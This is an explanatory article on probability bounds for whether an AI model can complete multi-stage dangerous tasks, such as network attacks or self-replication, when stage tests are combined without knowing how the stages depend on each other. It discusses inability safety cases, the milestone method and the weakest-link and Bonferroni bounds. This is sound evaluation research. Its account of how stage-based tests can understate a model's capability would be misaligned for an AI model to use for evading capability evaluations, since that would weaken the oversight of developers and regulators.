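# Bounding an AI model's chance of completing a multi-stage task when the dependence between stages is unknown

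## Why evaluators test a task stage by stage, and where independence enters

Before a new AI model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it can carry out dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company network or setting up copies of itself on rented servers. Most such tasks have several stages, and the model must complete them all. An evaluator who wants to show that a model will almost never complete the task can test each stage separately and multiply the success rates, which usually gives a very small number. Multiplying them assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at some stages doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Separate stage tests provide no evidence about whether this is true. How much the evaluator can conclude without assuming independence depends partly on elementary probability and partly on how AI models fail.

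### The inability argument

Such test results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases for AI are still largely an aspiration, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as a goal to build towards.

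*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that a model is safe into four kinds, using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, because the head of the security service vouches for its safety, or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The last case represents the inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

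In the standard argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies by which the model or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. The model fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning (extra training) on human demonstrations. The developer also has to argue that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability once in use, and that real attackers would not find much better strategies than the red team did. Any of these premises can be false for reasons unrelated to statistics.

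*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks, defining inability as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The template goes from an objective (no unacceptable cyber risk) to risk models, then to proxy tasks, and finally to evaluation results. In one risk model, a person without technical training, with the AI's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string.

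Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues declined to set a quantitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field had. They also warn that their argument could fail because interaction effects might make combined scores a poor measure of real capability, a concern similar to the one about multiplying stage rates.

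Evaluators can hardly avoid using probabilities, because the same model succeeds at the same task on some runs and fails on others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found large differences between repeated runs with identical agents and instructions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. "Cannot do the task" therefore has to mean "completes it with very small probability". Here, the probability of an event is the fraction of runs in which it would happen if the evaluator could repeat the run endlessly under the same conditions. The event of interest is end-to-end success, which means the model passes every stage in one run.

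### What full runs can establish

The most direct test is to run the whole task many times and count the successes. If the model completes the task with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ runs on average, which is why Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, call the method impractical for rare successes. A model that succeeds one time in 10,000 would need 10,000 runs on average.

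An inability argument needs a confidence limit, which is a bound computed from test data by a rule that is wrong at most a stated fraction of the time. Suppose the evaluator makes $n$ separate runs and all of them fail. A model with success probability $p$ would fail every run with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 97.5% upper confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability equals 2.5%, and any larger $p$ would make $n$ failures even less likely. Ten failed runs give a limit of about 31%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires about 36,900 runs, all of them failures.

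Actual evaluations fall far short of this. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the main test was a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute gave Anthropic's model ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and the model completed the whole attack in three of them. The next best model completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack.

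Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved that network in all 12 of its runs, so nobody could argue that it is unable to do the task. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and a developer might want to turn a record like that into a bound. As a rough estimate, at $50 and 5.3 hours each, 36,900 runs would cost about $1.8 million and take 22 years of running time, which could be split across many machines. A large developer could pay this, but it would use up much of the "few million dollars" that METR's example protocol allows for an entire evaluation, and it would cover only one task and one version of one model. A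 target of one in a million would cost a hundred times as much.

### The milestone method

Engineers who simulate rare failures have the same difficulty. Since the 1950s, they have dealt with it by splitting the path to a failure into steps that are each more likely than the failure itself. Phuong and colleagues (2024) brought a version of this approach to AI evaluation in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They designed their milestone method for tasks that a model never completes in full runs.

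1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, on the assumption that the model must pass all of them in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a starting state in which the earlier ones are already done. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person.
3. The model starts from each prepared state ten times, and the evaluator records how often it passes that milestone.
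4. The evaluator turns each count into a probability distribution for the success rate at that milestone. The calculation begins from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test.
5. The evaluator combines the distributions into one for the product of the rates, and reports the value that the product stays below with probability 97.5%.

The last figure is a Bayesian credible bound, which describes what someone who began with that prior should believe after the test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) stress in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that, unlike a confidence limit, it does not guarantee a maximum error rate that holds whatever the truth is.

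Testing stage by stage can save a lot of work. If a model passes each of a task's four stages one time in ten and completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs, a hundred full runs would have a 99% chance of containing no success. A hundred trials at each stage would yield about ten passes per stage, and the product of the four observed rates would have a standard error of about 64% of the true value. This estimate is crude, but its order of magnitude is roughly right. The four hundred stage trials need not take much more work than the hundred full runs, since each covers only part of the task. Højmark and colleagues proved that, with equal numbers of trials, the variance of the stage-based estimate is never larger than that of the full-run estimate, provided that the stage rates multiply to the rate for the whole task.

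One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. For such a record, the reported bound on the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700.

After ten failures at a single milestone, the uniform prior becomes a distribution with density $11(1-p)^{10}$, whose mean is 1/12 and whose 97.5% point is about 28%, so a success rate of one in four is still quite possible. If the evaluator had watched forty full runs fail, the same prior would have given a bound of about 8.6%. Forty failures spread over four milestones gave a bound more than 200 times lower, and the whole difference comes from multiplying the milestones' success rates together.

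Other papers have since adopted testing by stages. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a model with downloadable weights, reused some of the earlier paper's tasks and milestones. The model passed more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but still could not complete the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides typical cyberattacks into phases and looks for the bottleneck, the phase that requires the most resources from the attacker.

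### Where independence enters

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Two fair coins tossed separately both land heads a quarter of the time. If the coins are glued together side by side with both heads facing up, each still lands heads half the time, but both land heads in half of all tosses. If they are glued with one head up and one down, they never both land heads.

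Stages of a task can behave in the same way. Call the probability that a run of the model would pass a given stage, when started at it, the stage success rate. It is an average over all runs, including those that would have failed earlier and never reached the stage. Suppose a task has two stages and the model's rate is 0.1 at each. Here are three ways in which 1,000 runs could turn out:

| Outcome | Independent stages | Same runs pass both | No run passes both |
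|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass both stages | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Would pass only the first | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Would pass only the second | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Would pass neither | 810 | 900 | 800 |
| End-to-end success rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |

The middle column could arise simply because one run in ten hits on the right idea about how the target system works, and both stages are easy with that idea but hopeless without it. The idea is a shared cause, meaning an unobserved feature of the run that makes it more likely to pass several stages together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable decides every attempt and takes the favourable value with probability $r$, so the model gets through two stages with probability $r$ rather than the $r^2$ that independence would give. A weaker shared cause has a weaker effect. If a fifth of runs pass each stage independently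 half the time, and the rest always fail, the stage rates are again 0.1 and the end-to-end rate is 0.05, still five times the product of the stage rates. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that work through long chains of steps. When failures cluster in bad sessions, many steps succeed together in good ones, so the success rate over the whole chain can exceed the product of the step success rates.

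An evaluator who tests the two stages separately will see a pass rate near 0.1 at each stage in all three columns. Running more trials will make the two estimates more precise but won't show which column applies. Starting every trial afresh doesn't help either, because it makes the trials independent of one another but doesn't make the stages within a single run independent.

There is a version of the multiplication that needs no assumption. For any task whose $k$ stages must all be passed in order,

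$$P(\text{end-to-end success}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_k,$$

where $q_1$ is the success rate at the first stage and each later $q_i$ is the conditional success rate: the probability of passing stage $i$ among runs that have passed every earlier stage. Højmark and colleagues write the milestone method in this form. When the stages are independent, the conditional rates equal the stage success rates, and the evaluator may multiply either. In the middle column of the table they differ a great deal, since every run that passes the first stage also passes the second, which makes $q_2$ equal to 1. Ten fresh starts from a prepared state give the evaluator no runs that earned their way there, so using their pass rate as $q_2$ takes an assumption, and independence is the usual one.

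(The uniform priors in the milestone method are independent as well, but that is a separate matter. They describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the rates. An evaluator who knew all four rates exactly would still have to decide whether to multiply them.)

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, drawing on work by Bishop and Povyakalo on tests of system components, observe that if stage outcomes may depend on each other in any way, failure-free testing of the parts gains nothing over testing the whole. The factor of 200 in the "Implement paper" bound would then be lost.

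Two invented four-stage tasks serve as examples. In the UNEVEN task, the stage success rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and their product is 0.0081, or about 1 in 123. In the EQUAL task, all four rates are 0.1, and their product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If an evaluator knows these rates exactly but has no reason to trust the products, how large could the end-to-end success rate be?

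## The lower and upper bounds when only the stage rates are known

Write $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ for the success rates at the $k$ stages of a task. Whatever the dependence between the stages,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_k - (k-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{end-to-end success}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \ldots, p_k).$$

So the end-to-end success rate could be as high as 0.05 in the UNEVEN task, about six times the independence product (the product of the stage success rates), and as high as 0.1 in the EQUAL task, a thousand times the independence product. The lower bound is 0 for both tasks, because their stage rates add up to 1.85 and 0.4, which are both less than the 3 that the formula subtracts.

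Mathematicians call the two sides the Fréchet bounds. The right-hand side is also called the weakest-link bound, because it equals the lowest stage rate. The left-hand side is also called the Bonferroni lower bound. Both are dependence-free, meaning they hold whatever the statistical dependence between stages.

### Proofs of the two bounds

The upper bound holds because a run that completes the task must pass the stage with the lowest pass rate. In the UNEVEN task, that is the last stage, which 50 of 1,000 runs would pass on average. Every run that completes the task is among those 50, so the end-to-end rate can't exceed 0.05. The same argument works for any other stage but gives a higher bound.

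Counting failures gives the lower bound. If a task has four stages, each with a success rate of 0.95, an average of 50 out of 1,000 runs fail at each stage. If no run fails at more than one stage, 200 runs fail and 800 pass every stage. If some runs fail at more than one, fewer than 200 runs fail and more than 800 pass. The end-to-end success rate is therefore at least 0.80. It is at most 0.95, the rate for a single stage, and it would be 0.815 if the stages were independent.

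In general, stage $i$ has a failure rate of $1 - p_i$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Applied to the failures, it gives

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le (1-p_1) + \cdots + (1-p_k) = k - (p_1 + \cdots + p_k).$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the Bonferroni lower bound. If the result is negative, the bound is 0, since a probability cannot be negative.

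### Why neither bound can be tighter

We can show that the stage rates alone never justify a tighter bound by describing, for any set of rates, one pattern of runs that reaches the upper bound and one that reaches the lower. A tighter bound would rule out at least one of these patterns, even though both are consistent with the rates.

The upper bound is reached if each run gets one random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and passes stage $i$ exactly when that same number is below $p_i$. Stage $i$ then has success rate $p_i$, as required. A run passes every stage when its number is below the smallest $p_i$, which happens with probability $\min(p_1, \ldots, p_k)$. In the UNEVEN task, 5% of runs would pass all four stages, 25% only the first three, 30% only the first two, 30% only the first, and 10% none.

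In a real agent, the number would stand for a shared cause, such as how well the model has understood the target network. The stages would differ only in difficulty, so any run that could pass the hardest could pass the others.

Reaching the bound doesn't require such a complete ranking of runs, however. The end-to-end rate always equals

$$p_{\min} \times P(\text{would pass all the others} \mid \text{would pass the weakest stage}),$$

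where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest stage rate. Only the second factor is unknown, and the weakest-link bound sets it to 1. For UNEVEN, independence would make it $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.162$. A value close to 1 is not far-fetched there, because a run good enough to pass a stage that defeats 95% of runs may well be good enough for one that defeats 10%. In the EQUAL task, independence would make the factor 0.001, and reaching the bound would require the same tenth of runs to pass all four stages without exception. Any luck peculiar to a single stage would keep the agent below the bound. The stage rates don't show how far below.

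The probability of completing every stage is lowest when the failures at different stages overlap as little as possible. *The Frechet Probability Bounds*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the lower bound by placing two events on a line from 0 to 1 with as little overlap as possible. If the events have probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, one covers 0 to 0.5 and the other covers 0.3 to 1. They still overlap between 0.3 and 0.5, so both happen with probability at least 0.2.

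With more than two stages, it is simpler to place the failures. Draw one random number per run as before. Stage 1 fails if the number lands in a segment of length $1 - p_1$ that starts at 0, stage 2 fails if it lands in a segment of length $1 - p_2$ that starts where the previous one ends, and so on. If the lengths add up to less than 1, the segments don't overlap, and the uncovered length equals the Bonferroni lower bound. For four stages at 0.95, the segments cover the line from 0 to 0.2, leaving 0.8 uncovered.

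If the lengths add up to 1 or more, we can bend the line into a circle and keep laying the segments one after another past the starting point. No segment is longer than the circle, so every stage keeps its own failure rate. Together the segments cover the whole circle, so every run fails at least one stage and the end-to-end rate is 0. For the EQUAL task, 10% of runs would pass only the first stage, 10% only the second, 10% only the third and 10% only the fourth, while the other 60% would pass none.

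An agent would come close to this if whatever helped it at one stage hurt it at another. For example, an agent that scans a network aggressively may find the weak machine but set off the alarm, while one that moves quietly may avoid the alarm but find nothing. This is plausible with two stages, but it is harder to see why successes at all four stages of the EQUAL task would exclude one another. When the stage rates are high, the required pattern is much less extreme, because the agent makes only occasional mistakes and never two in the same run.

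Every end-to-end rate between the bounds is also consistent with the stage rates. If some runs follow the pattern for the upper bound and the rest follow the pattern for the lower one, the stage rates stay the same. As the fraction following the upper-bound pattern rises from 0 to 1, the end-to-end rate rises from the lower bound to the upper bound.

The upper and lower bounds differ in a way that matters only if the evaluator can change how strict the stages are. Suppose that a run passes a stage by finishing it within a time limit. A single pattern of runs, in which the fastest run at one stage is also the fastest at every other, reaches the upper bound for every choice of limits. With three or more stages, a single pattern can do the same for the lower bound only in rare cases, as Rüschendorf (2017) notes in *Improved Hoeffding–Fréchet bounds and applications to VaR estimates*, but each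 choice of limits still has some pattern that reaches it.

### How the bounds change with the number of stages

In the table below, every stage of a task has the same success rate. The cells under each number of stages give the Bonferroni lower bound, followed by the independence product in brackets.

| Rate at every stage | 2 stages | 4 stages | 10 stages | Weakest-link bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
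| 0.1 | 0 (0.01) | 0 (0.0001) | 0 (1 in 10 billion) | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.063) | 0 (0.001) | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 (0.64) | 0.2 (0.41) | 0 (0.11) | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 (0.903) | 0.8 (0.815) | 0.5 (0.60) | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 (0.980) | 0.96 (0.961) | 0.9 (0.904) | 0.99 |

The lower bound is above zero only if $p_1 + \cdots + p_k > k - 1$. Dividing both sides by $k$ turns this into a condition on the average stage rate:

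$$\frac{p_1 + \cdots + p_k}{k} > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The lower bound is positive only when the average stage rate exceeds 50% for two stages, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 96.9% for a 32-step attack. The failure rates add up to the average number of stages that a run would fail, so this condition is the same as requiring that number to be below one. The UNEVEN task has an average rate of about 46%, which means about 2.15 failed stages per run, so its lower bound is zero.

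The weakest-link upper bound depends only on the lowest stage rate, not on the number of stages. It is 0.1 for a task with two stages at 0.1 and for a task with ten. Adding a stage lowers the bound only if the model does worse at the new stage than at every existing one. The independence product, by contrast, falls with every added stage that the model sometimes fails.

How finely an evaluator divides a task can change both the product of the stage rates and the weakest-link bound, which is the lowest stage rate. Suppose a model passes a stage only in the one run in ten where it hits on the right idea, and the evaluator splits the stage into two halves that both depend on that idea. Each half then has a rate of 0.1, and the product for this part of the task drops from 0.1 to 0.01, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who relies on the weakest-link bound gains nothing by splitting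 a difficult stage into easier pieces, because a run that passes the whole stage passes both halves, so neither half can have a lower rate than the stage had. Splitting can even loosen the bound. If the halves were independent and each had a rate of about 0.32, the product would stay at 0.1 but the upper bound for this part would rise to 0.32.

Dependence can also raise the end-to-end rate above the product by more than it can lower it. In the table, the product is closer to the lower bound than to the upper one in every case except two stages at 0.5, where it is halfway. For the EQUAL task, multiplying the rates can overstate the chance of success by at most 0.0001 but can understate it by up to 0.0999, and understatement is the dangerous error in an inability argument.

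### Refuting a claim of inability

The lower bound can refute an inability argument but can't support one. Suppose that a safety case tolerates one end-to-end success in 1,000 runs, and that the four stage success rates are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7. The failure rates add up to 0.75, so the model completes at least 25% of runs if these rates carry over to full runs. This holds even in the worst case, where the failures at different stages all fall on different runs. In general, the model exceeds a tolerated rate of $t$ whenever the failure rates add up to less than $1 - t$.

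Testers could soon detect a model this capable by running the whole task, since an end-to-end rate of 25% gives a 94% chance of at least one success in ten runs. The lower bound is therefore most useful when nobody can run the whole task, perhaps because the stages are in separate test environments or because completing the task would do real damage. A lower bound of zero doesn't count in the developer's favour, because a model that passes each of two stages half the time has a lower bound of zero but might still complete half of all runs.

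### When the stage rates are uncertain

An evaluator may know only that each rate $p_i$ lies somewhere between $a_i$ and $b_i$. Raising a stage rate never lowers either bound, so the lowest possible rates give the lower bound and the highest possible rates give the upper one:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; a_1 + \cdots + a_k - (k-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{end-to-end success}) \;\le\; \min(b_1, \ldots, b_k).$$

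These bounds can't be tighter either, as long as the rates can take any combination of values within their intervals. The true rates might all be at the top of their intervals, with the runs following the pattern that reaches the upper bound, or all at the bottom, with the failures spread over as many runs as possible.

For four stages whose rates lie between 0.9 and 0.98, the end-to-end rate is between 0.6 and 0.98. For a version of UNEVEN with intervals of 0.8 to 0.95, 0.45 to 0.75, 0.15 to 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.15, the end-to-end rate is between 0 and 0.15. Knowing the first three rates more precisely would not lower the upper limit unless one of them turned out to be below 0.15.

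When each stage's rate is known only to within an interval, the upper bound is the smallest of the intervals' upper ends. If one stage has a rate between 0.02 and 0.3 and another has a rate between 0.1 and 0.15, the bound is 0.15. The second stage sets it, even though the first may be much harder. Intervals estimated from test data may not contain the true rates, and a confidence limit has to allow for that.

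### Where the bounds come from

The English logician George Boole derived both limits in 1854 by counting the members of classes. The number of things with two properties can't exceed the number with either one, and it can't be less than those two numbers added together minus the total number of things. Boole extended both rules to any number of properties and then replaced the counts with probabilities. He credited the lower limit for two properties to Augustus De Morgan, whose example was that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both.

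Fréchet's *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) gave bounds on the probability that at least one of several events happens. As stated in Boros's *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, this probability is at least that of the most likely event and at most the sum of all the events' probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger), and neither bound can be tighter. If the events are failures at the stages, subtracting both bounds from 1 gives the two bounds on the probability of end-to-end success.

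Bonferroni's *Teoria statistica delle classi e calcolo delle probabilità* is usually dated 1936, although both Boros and *Probability Bounds with Cherry Trees* give 1937. Its inequalities use the probabilities of pairs, triples and larger groups of events to bound the probability that at least one event happens. The simplest uses only the probabilities of single events and is the union bound.

Fréchet (1940), in *Conditions d’existence de systèmes d’événements associés à certaines probabilités*, called the independence assumption "so convenient but so narrow" and described several years of efforts to do without it, listing Boole first among the contributors. To determine when a given set of numbers can be the probabilities of some system of events, Fréchet chose a point at random on the segment from 0 to 1 and let each event happen when the point landed in certain parts of the segment. The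 patterns of runs described above use the same method.

In the same year, Wassily Hoeffding published papers on pairs of random quantities whose separate distributions are known. According to the biographical memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, these were his first papers, written in German and based on his doctoral research in Berlin. In *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, Whitt (1976) credits Hoeffding's 1940 work and a 1951 paper by Fréchet with introducing the two extreme cases, where the quantities are as positively or as negatively correlated as possible. The proof that the lower bound can't be tighter for more than two quantities came later, and Rüschendorf traces it to his own 1981 paper.

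Boole also asked, more generally, how large or small the probability of one combination of events can be, given the probabilities of some others. Boros credits Theodore Hailperin with turning this problem into a linear program in 1965. The unknowns are the probabilities of every pattern of success and failure across the stages, and a four-stage task has 16 such patterns. Solving the program gives the smallest and largest end-to-end rates consistent with the known probabilities, and Hailperin's result guarantees that no tighter limits exist. The program can also include measured rates of joint success, but the number of patterns doubles with each added stage.

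Papers on AI agents still rederive the bounds, usually to guarantee that a system works. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states both as a "serial law" for a chain of problem-solvers that succeeds only if every one of them does. It treats the sum of the failure rates as an error budget, which amounts to using the lower bound. It also says that a chain's reliability falls geometrically with its length, but this is true only if the stages are independent. Under the upper bound in the same law, a chain of any length can be as reliable as its weakest stage.

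Not knowing the dependence between stages makes little difference when the goal is to guarantee success. To ensure that a ten-stage chain works at least 95% of the time, an engineer who assumes nothing about dependence needs an average failure rate of at most 0.50% per stage, compared with 0.51% if the stages are independent. The dependence matters much more when the goal is to guarantee failure. To show that a model completes a four-stage task at most once in 10,000 runs, a success rate of 0.1 at every stage is enough if the stages are independent. Without that assumption, at least one stage must have a success rate of 0.0001 or less.

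Developers who rely on several safeguards at once face the same problem, since harm occurs only if all of them fail. Srivastava (2026) considers two safeguards with failure rates of 10% and 20% in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Multiplying the rates would give a 2% chance that both fail, but Srivastava uses the interval from 0 to 10% unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

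## Which probability a stage trial measures

The Fréchet bounds limit how often a single run passes every stage. A stage trial starts a new run partway through the task, from a state the evaluator has prepared, and ends it after one stage. So no run in the test data attempts two stages, and most full runs of a weak model would never reach the later stages. To apply the bounds to stage trials, the evaluator must therefore define what it means to say that a run would pass a stage it never reaches.

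### Stages that a run never reaches

A hypothetical table has a row for every possible run and a column for every stage. The entry for a run at stage 3 is "yes" if the run would pass stage 3 when started there from the prepared state. The run has this entry even if it would fail stage 1. Everything that doesn't depend on where the run starts, such as its server or the random numbers used to choose the model's words, stays the same across the row.

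Statisticians call such entries potential outcomes. Liu and Qian (2026) use them in *Reach or Solve?* to compare two versions of a model that start from the same state. They define this state to include the task, the condition of the environment, the history the model can see and the number of actions it has left. Any of these except the task can differ between a prepared state and one that a real run reaches.

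The share of "yes" entries in a column is the success rate for that stage. The share of rows with "yes" in every column is the probability of completing the whole task, which the Fréchet bounds limit. A stage trial reveals one entry from a random row, and a trial at another stage uses a different row, so the evaluator never learns how the entries line up within a row. The bounds hold however the entries line up, so they remain valid even if it is arbitrary to call a run started at stage 3 "the same run" as one that failed at stage 1.

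A full run shows the entries in order, as long as the prepared states match the ones it reaches. It stops at the first "no", so it provides no evidence about later stages. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, with a security task in which the model has to find a generated value, carry out further steps and then reuse the value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed the task, which made it look bad at reusing information. But many of the failed runs had never found the value, and most of the runs that did find it went on to finish. The paper therefore separates how often runs reach the point where the ability is needed from how often they succeed after reaching it.

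### Why the chain rule is exact

The end-to-end rate always equals the product of the conditional success rates, $q_1 \times \cdots \times q_k$. This is the chain rule of probability, and counting shows why it holds without independence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs pass the first stage, 30 of those 200 pass the second, and 6 of those 30 pass the third. The product is

$$\frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{30}{200} \times \frac{6}{30} = \frac{6}{1000}.$$

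When the stage pass rates are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving the number of runs that passed every stage divided by the number that started. This holds regardless of why the 30 runs succeeded.

Liu and Qian's data show the same thing on simulated household chores. Their stage boundary was any state exactly two actions from success. A model trained to imitate demonstrations reached such a state in 16 of 120 runs and finished 7 of them. A version trained by reinforcement learning reached one in 99 of 120 runs and finished 95. Multiplying the share of runs that reached the boundary by the share of those that finished gives the end-to-end rates, 5.8% and 79.2%.

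A product of stage rates can therefore be wrong only if its factors are not the true conditional rates. Suppose that half of all runs are "good" and pass each of two stages with probability 0.2, independently, while the other half never pass either stage. Of 1,000 runs, 500 are good, and 100 of those pass the first stage. All 100 are good runs, so 20 of them also pass the second, which makes the end-to-end rate 0.02.

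Separate trials of the second stage include equal numbers of good and bad runs, so the measured rate is 0.1, the same as at the first stage. Multiplying the two measured rates gives 0.01, half the true rate of 0.02. The second factor in the chain rule should be 0.2, because only good runs pass the first stage. The weakest-link bound of 0.1 is correct but five times the true rate. With four such stages, the true rate would be 0.0008, eight times the product of the measured rates, and the weakest-link bound would still be 0.1.

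An evaluator can try to measure the conditional rates directly. Højmark and colleagues picked a run at random from those in which the model had passed the previous milestone, and let the model continue from there with the messages that run had left, rather than from a human-written solution. This gives the right conditional rate if whatever makes a run likely to succeed is in the saved record, such as a correct guess about the target in the model's notes. The continued run may not keep an advantage from outside the record, such as a faster server, in which case the measured rate falls back towards 0.1.

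Continuing real runs also requires that some of them passed the earlier stages. In an inability argument, the model has usually never passed the first stage, so there are no successful runs to continue.

### A condition for multiplying measured rates

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a condition under which measured rates can be multiplied to get an upper bound. After every possible history, the next attempt at stage $i$ must succeed with probability at most $p_i$, the rate in trials from the prepared state. The history includes the model's memory, its random choices and the state of the software that runs it. The model must also be unable to skip a stage.

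For a run that gets one attempt at each stage, the proof takes two lines. The conditional success rate $q_i$ is an average over the histories of all runs that reach stage $i$. If no history gives a chance above $p_i$, the average can't exceed $p_i$ either, so

$$q_1 \times \cdots \times q_k \le p_1 \times \cdots \times p_k.$$

The condition doesn't require independence, since success at one stage may lower the chance of success at the next.

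Runs that allow retries need a larger bound, because each retry is another chance to succeed. Suppose a task has four stages, the model has at most a 0.1 chance of passing a stage on each attempt, and it gets ten attempts in total across all stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 0.0007 if every failure sends the model back to the start, and 0.021 if the model keeps its progress.

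Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the same reasoning to put a lower bound on the chance of success. In their procedure, a model solves a problem in steps, checks each result, and retries from the last accepted result after a rejection. If the model has at least probability $p$ of getting the next step right after every correct history, it gets all $N$ steps right with probability at least $p^N$. In their example, there are 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The whole chain is then right more than 95.6% of the time, whatever the dependence between steps.

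An inability argument is hard to make from stage trials because they measure averages, while the condition requires a maximum. In the example with good and bad runs, the chance of passing the second stage after passing the first is 0.2, so the measured 0.1 is not a valid cap. A valid cap of 0.2 at each stage would give an upper bound of 0.04, but 0.2 cannot be inferred from the trial results. When some runs are more capable than others, the most capable have a better than average chance of passing. The average is then a valid cap only if the states that real runs reach are hard enough to cancel this advantage.

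Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use their example of a hidden variable that decides every attempt to show how far off the product of average caps can be. The variable works like a coin, tossed once before each run, that lands favourably with probability $r$. A cap of $r$ holds on average at both stages, but a run that passes the first must have had a favourable toss, so it is certain to pass the second. The end-to-end rate therefore equals the weakest-link bound, $r$. If $r$ is 0.01, the model completes one run in 100, but multiplying the two caps gives one in 10,000.

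The recalculation of what ten failures at each of four milestones establish depends on the cap holding however the earlier stages went, and stage trials cannot confirm that.

### What the weakest-link bound needs

The weakest-link bound needs much less. Let $w$ be the stage with the lowest measured rate, $p_w$. The proof has three steps:

1. A run that completes the task passes stage $w$.
2. A run that passes stage $w$ from the state it reached would also pass it in a trial from the prepared state.
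3. The fraction of all runs that would pass such a trial is $p_w$.

It follows that at most a fraction $p_w$ of runs complete the task. (Step 3 treats the rate as known exactly.)

These steps do not involve how success at stage $w$ is related to success at other stages. A shared cause, such as the hidden coin, changes which "yes" entries appear in the same row but does not change the share of "yes" entries in column $w$.

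The bound also holds even if the runs that reach a late stage are more capable than average. In the UNEVEN task, 5% of all runs would pass the last stage and 30% would pass the third. If the same 30% of runs pass the first three stages and include all of that 5%, one in six of the runs that reach the last stage will pass it. That is more than three times the measured rate. An evaluator who multiplied the measured rates would miss this increase. The weakest-link bound still holds because it limits successes as a fraction of all runs, and that fraction is still 5%.

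Step 2 is a strict form of the transport assumption, which is that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states real runs reach. The proof would also work if Step 2 held only on average, meaning that at least as many of the runs that reach stage $w$ would pass it from the prepared state as from the state they reached. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that stage trials don't test the assumption, since every trial starts from a prepared state.

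If step 1 or step 2 fails for some runs, a weaker bound remains. The runs that complete the task divide into those that would have passed the trial at stage $w$ and those that would have failed it, so

$$P(\text{end-to-end success}) \le p_w + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a run completes the task even though it would have failed the trial. When $p_w$ is 0.05, a $\delta$ of 0.001 hardly matters. When $p_w$ is 0.0001, the same $\delta$ makes the bound eleven times as large. The smaller the probability a developer wants to claim, the more the claim depends on the stage trial being a fair copy of the real stage.

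### Prepared states that are too hard

Step 2 fails if a run can pass the weakest stage from the state it reached but not from the prepared one. This can happen when the model learns something on the way. Suppose every run has a 0.1 chance of passing the first of two stages, and the model works out the layout of the target network in the process. With that knowledge, it passes the second stage with probability 0.9. The evaluator's prepared state gives the model access to the right machine but no knowledge of the layout, and trials from it succeed with probability 0.02. The weakest-link bound is then 0.02, but the model completes the whole task with probability 0.09.

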